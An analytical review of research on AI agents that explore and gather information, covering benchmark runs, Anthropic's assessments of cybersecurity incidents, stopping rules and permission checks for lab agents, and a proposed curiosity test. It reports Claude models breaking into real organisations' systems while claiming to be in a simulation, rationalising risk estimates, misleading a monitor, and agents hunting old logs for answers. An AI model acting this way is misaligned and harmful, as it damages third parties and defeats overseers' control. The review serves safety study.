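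In a second benchmark, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material. The first 15 experiments carried no penalty, and each further one lowered the score. When the models could write their own programs, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and found the best materials, while GPT-5.4 ran about 35. Two agents with the same instructions and the same penalty for experiments can therefore explore very different amounts. If each experiment carried a one-in-1,000 risk of an accident, the risk of at least one accident would be about 15 per cent for Gemini 3.1 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.4.

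### Looking for old answers

In some early runs, the agents could see logs or working folders from previous attempts, and some tried to read these instead of working out the rules from new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as "moral cheating", because old logs are relevant evidence, which a capable agent will look for. ARIA calls it "smart behaviour in an underspecified environment", although it spoils a benchmark whose runs are supposed to be independent.

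This explanation seems right, because the logs were directly relevant to the task and reading them was easier than repeating the experiments. It also fits the argument that most goals favour gathering information. But the same explanation would apply to a robot that read its owner's letters to learn about its job, so whether such a search is harmless depends on what the agent can access.

Rowstron and Chadha address this by controlling what the agents can access. They now isolate each run and restrict its memory. They also recommend explicit rules about which information is available, and records that trace every observation to an experiment. In some runs of the materials benchmark, they let agents pass on general advice, such as checking a promising result twice, while a filter removed exact answers. The agents are still as ready to look for shortcuts, so this approach stops working if the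 isolation fails.

### Agents that said they were in a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude models. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had explained in July that the exercises prescribed no method. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, and did not list the systems it was allowed to attack. The tests were meant to be isolated, but a configuration error let the model reach the real internet. In four incidents, involving four models and seven runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

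Letting an agent attack anything it can reach is harmless in a sealed simulation, just as a guide agent can safely make mistakes in a simulator. Here the testers wrongly believed the simulation was sealed. In two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, the model also wrote that it was in a simulation, so its reluctance to harm real organisations did little to protect them. In the third, the model recognised that a company was real but assumed, without checking, that it was part of the exercise.

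At first Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. To see how the model had treated the evidence, researchers showed each result from the incident separately to fresh copies of it. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

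The researchers also replayed moments from the incident with altered evidence. Some replays started when the model was about to commit to publishing the software. In these, it wrote that its target might be real about 11 per cent of the time, and about 88 per cent of the time when there were clearer signs that the target was real. But it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way. It reliably gave up on publishing only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

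In another replay, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent, adjusting its estimate to fit what it was doing. Suppose harming a real organisation is 100 times as bad as failing the exercise. With a 5 per cent chance that the target is real, the expected harm is five times the most the model could gain, so it should have stopped even if its estimate was sincere.

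Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", by interpreting evidence in ways that justified their actions, and "recklessness", by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight.

One internal research model lost contact with its target when the target machine shut down automatically, and then ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real. It judged that 31 per cent of the evidence pointed to a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece judged that 66 per cent did. The original model concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point.

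The model gathered plenty of evidence and then misread it, perhaps because one of the two possible answers would have ended its task. Good's theorem assumes that an agent updates its beliefs correctly, so it doesn't apply to an agent like this. Another replay supports this explanation for the misreading. When the instructions allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Permission to stop may therefore be a simple safeguard for an agent told to find something out.

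Reminders were less dependable. A message limiting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task stopped it 90 per cent of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The model's account of its situation also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about half when it could not.

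Anthropic did not trace the incident to a single cause. It suggests that its models may tend to think they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Mythos 5's training also omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, which Anthropic now considers a mistake. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so the 30 per cent figure may be a poor guide to how they would treat real systems.

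A similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had deliberately left internet access on, so a configuration error can't explain it. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

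### Withdrawing a conclusion

An agent that misjudges its own evidence needs a check that does not depend on its reasoning. Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, propose one for agents that run scientific experiments. Their program, CARTOGRAPH, works from a library of possible explanations. It selects the experiment that will reveal the most about whatever earlier results left undetermined, and it marks a question as resolved when nothing in the library remains undetermined. If even the best explanation fits the data badly, it names none.

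The third rule is needed because a process of elimination can produce a winner even when every candidate is wrong. Suppose the library contains two explanations for a cold room, a broken pump and a closed valve, when in fact someone has left a window open. Further tests may rule out the valve and leave the pump as the clear favourite. CARTOGRAPH therefore calculates

ρ = misfit of the best explanation / size of the main features in the data,

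and refuses if ρ is above a threshold, usually 0.25. This addresses the problem of a missing theory, which Bengio's predictor also faces.

Shah and Kartik tested the rule on simulated data about how the body processes a drug. In three cases the true mechanism was missing from the library. CARTOGRAPH at first named a wrong explanation in all three, then withdrew each one as more results came in and ρ rose to between 0.26 and 0.34. In a fourth case, whose mechanism was in the library, ρ ended at 0.13 and the program kept its answer. A simpler method, which measured how uncertain the best explanation's predictions were, flagged none of the four cases. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because at 0.30 the program would have kept one of the wrong explanations, and at 0.35 it would have kept all three.

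Shah and Kartik also checked 40 successes reported by A-Lab, an automated laboratory that makes new materials. People who later reanalysed the data by hand had found four of these claims inconclusive. CARTOGRAPH flagged all four and passed 32 of the 36 confirmed claims, so half of its eight alarms were false. The 32 passes are weaker evidence than the four correct flags because they had used confirmed claims to set the threshold, but four is a very small sample.

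In this design, refusal applies only to claims. After refusing, the program flags the problem and goes on to the next experiment, however dangerous. Pausing to call a person would be safer, because a library that can't explain the last result may not predict what the next experiment will do either.

### Measuring only what someone has approved

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, restrict an agent's actions instead of its conclusions. Their agent chooses which chemical samples to measure on a laboratory instrument and interprets the results. Before it begins, a researcher approves the objective, the method, the permitted samples and the number of injections, each of which measures one sample. The researcher must also switch on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent doesn't need approval for each measurement, but it can't control the instrument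 directly. Separate software compares every request with the approved limits, and the computer beside the instrument runs further checks.

The safe exploration algorithms limit an expected cost, which the agent has to estimate. These checks only test whether a sample is on the approved list, so they require no estimate of harm. That makes them easy to enforce, but someone has to judge beforehand that everything on the list is safe.

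In the trial, the agent compared six oxidants at four strengths to see which produced the most of a particular dye. Including four controls, there were 28 samples. The agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results during one period of almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. Its ranking of the oxidants matched the ranking produced by conventional software.

The agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. Eleven were duplicates or scheduling conflicts, such as a request for a sample that was already in the queue. In the other, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission to act. When refused, it posted a request for the researcher to review. The checks worked, but this agent never tried to get around them, so the trial shows little about how well they would stop an agent as persistent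 as Mythos 5.

The people involved did get around them. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every sample measured, which required raising the limit from 20 injections to 30. The software had no procedure for amending an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the records without formal approval. The campaign used 20 injections, but the limit didn't cover another 12 that took place outside it. The agent submitted 11 of those before the researcher had approved the campaign. Liu and colleagues have not tested the emergency stop in operation, and they point out that the checks don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

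They then replayed the stored measurements to see how the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, would explore with different injection budgets. It never found the best reaction with one or two injections, but found it in two of three campaigns with four and in every campaign with eight or more. It typically measured the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. But when it had enough injections for all 28 samples, it worked through them in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st. That was a single campaign, but it suggests that a budget can change how an agent explores as well as how much. If an owner sets a generous limit as a precaution, her robot may try everything as a result.

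### A test with no task

People had given each of these agents a task that explains why it searched. Albert was looking for rules that the old logs contained, the Claude models were looking for hidden data, and the laboratory agent had to find the best reaction. The laboratory agent kept measuring after it had found the best sample, but this was also part of its task, because it couldn't know the sample was the best without checking others. These cases therefore can't show whether an agent would gather information without a goal to use it for.

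A direct test could put a language-model agent in a virtual office, cut off from real systems. Researchers would give one group of agents a job at the start, tell a second group that a job would come after 50 steps, and tell a third that no job would come. Any agent could do nothing or end the session early. The office would contain a floor plan that helps with almost any job, a maintenance log from an unrelated building, a drawer of private letters that mention likely jobs, and a sealed meter that the agent could read only by breaking it. It would also need activities that provide no information, such as stacking boxes, since a language model may act simply because someone has prompted it.

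If the third group studied the office as thoroughly as the second, they could not be doing it to prepare for a later job. Studying the unrelated log would be the clearest sign of curiosity, since the log is useless for every job. If agents opened the letters or broke the meter only when they expected a job, they would be treating information as a means to that job, and the results would show how much harm they were willing to do to get it.

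Albert's three runs per world would be far too few for this. With 100 agents in each group, a difference between 30 and 10 per cent would be more than three times its standard error. The researchers would also have to account for agents that behave differently because they think nothing around them is real. They could make some of the damage real but minor, and tell the agent so. For example, the broken meter could erase an hour of a colleague's work, with the colleague's consent.

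The same test could show whether training an agent to explore leaves a lasting habit, as Brown and Young's results suggest it might. Researchers could run it on copies of one model saved before and after training on research tasks. If only the later copy read the unrelated log when it expected no job, the training would be the likely cause.
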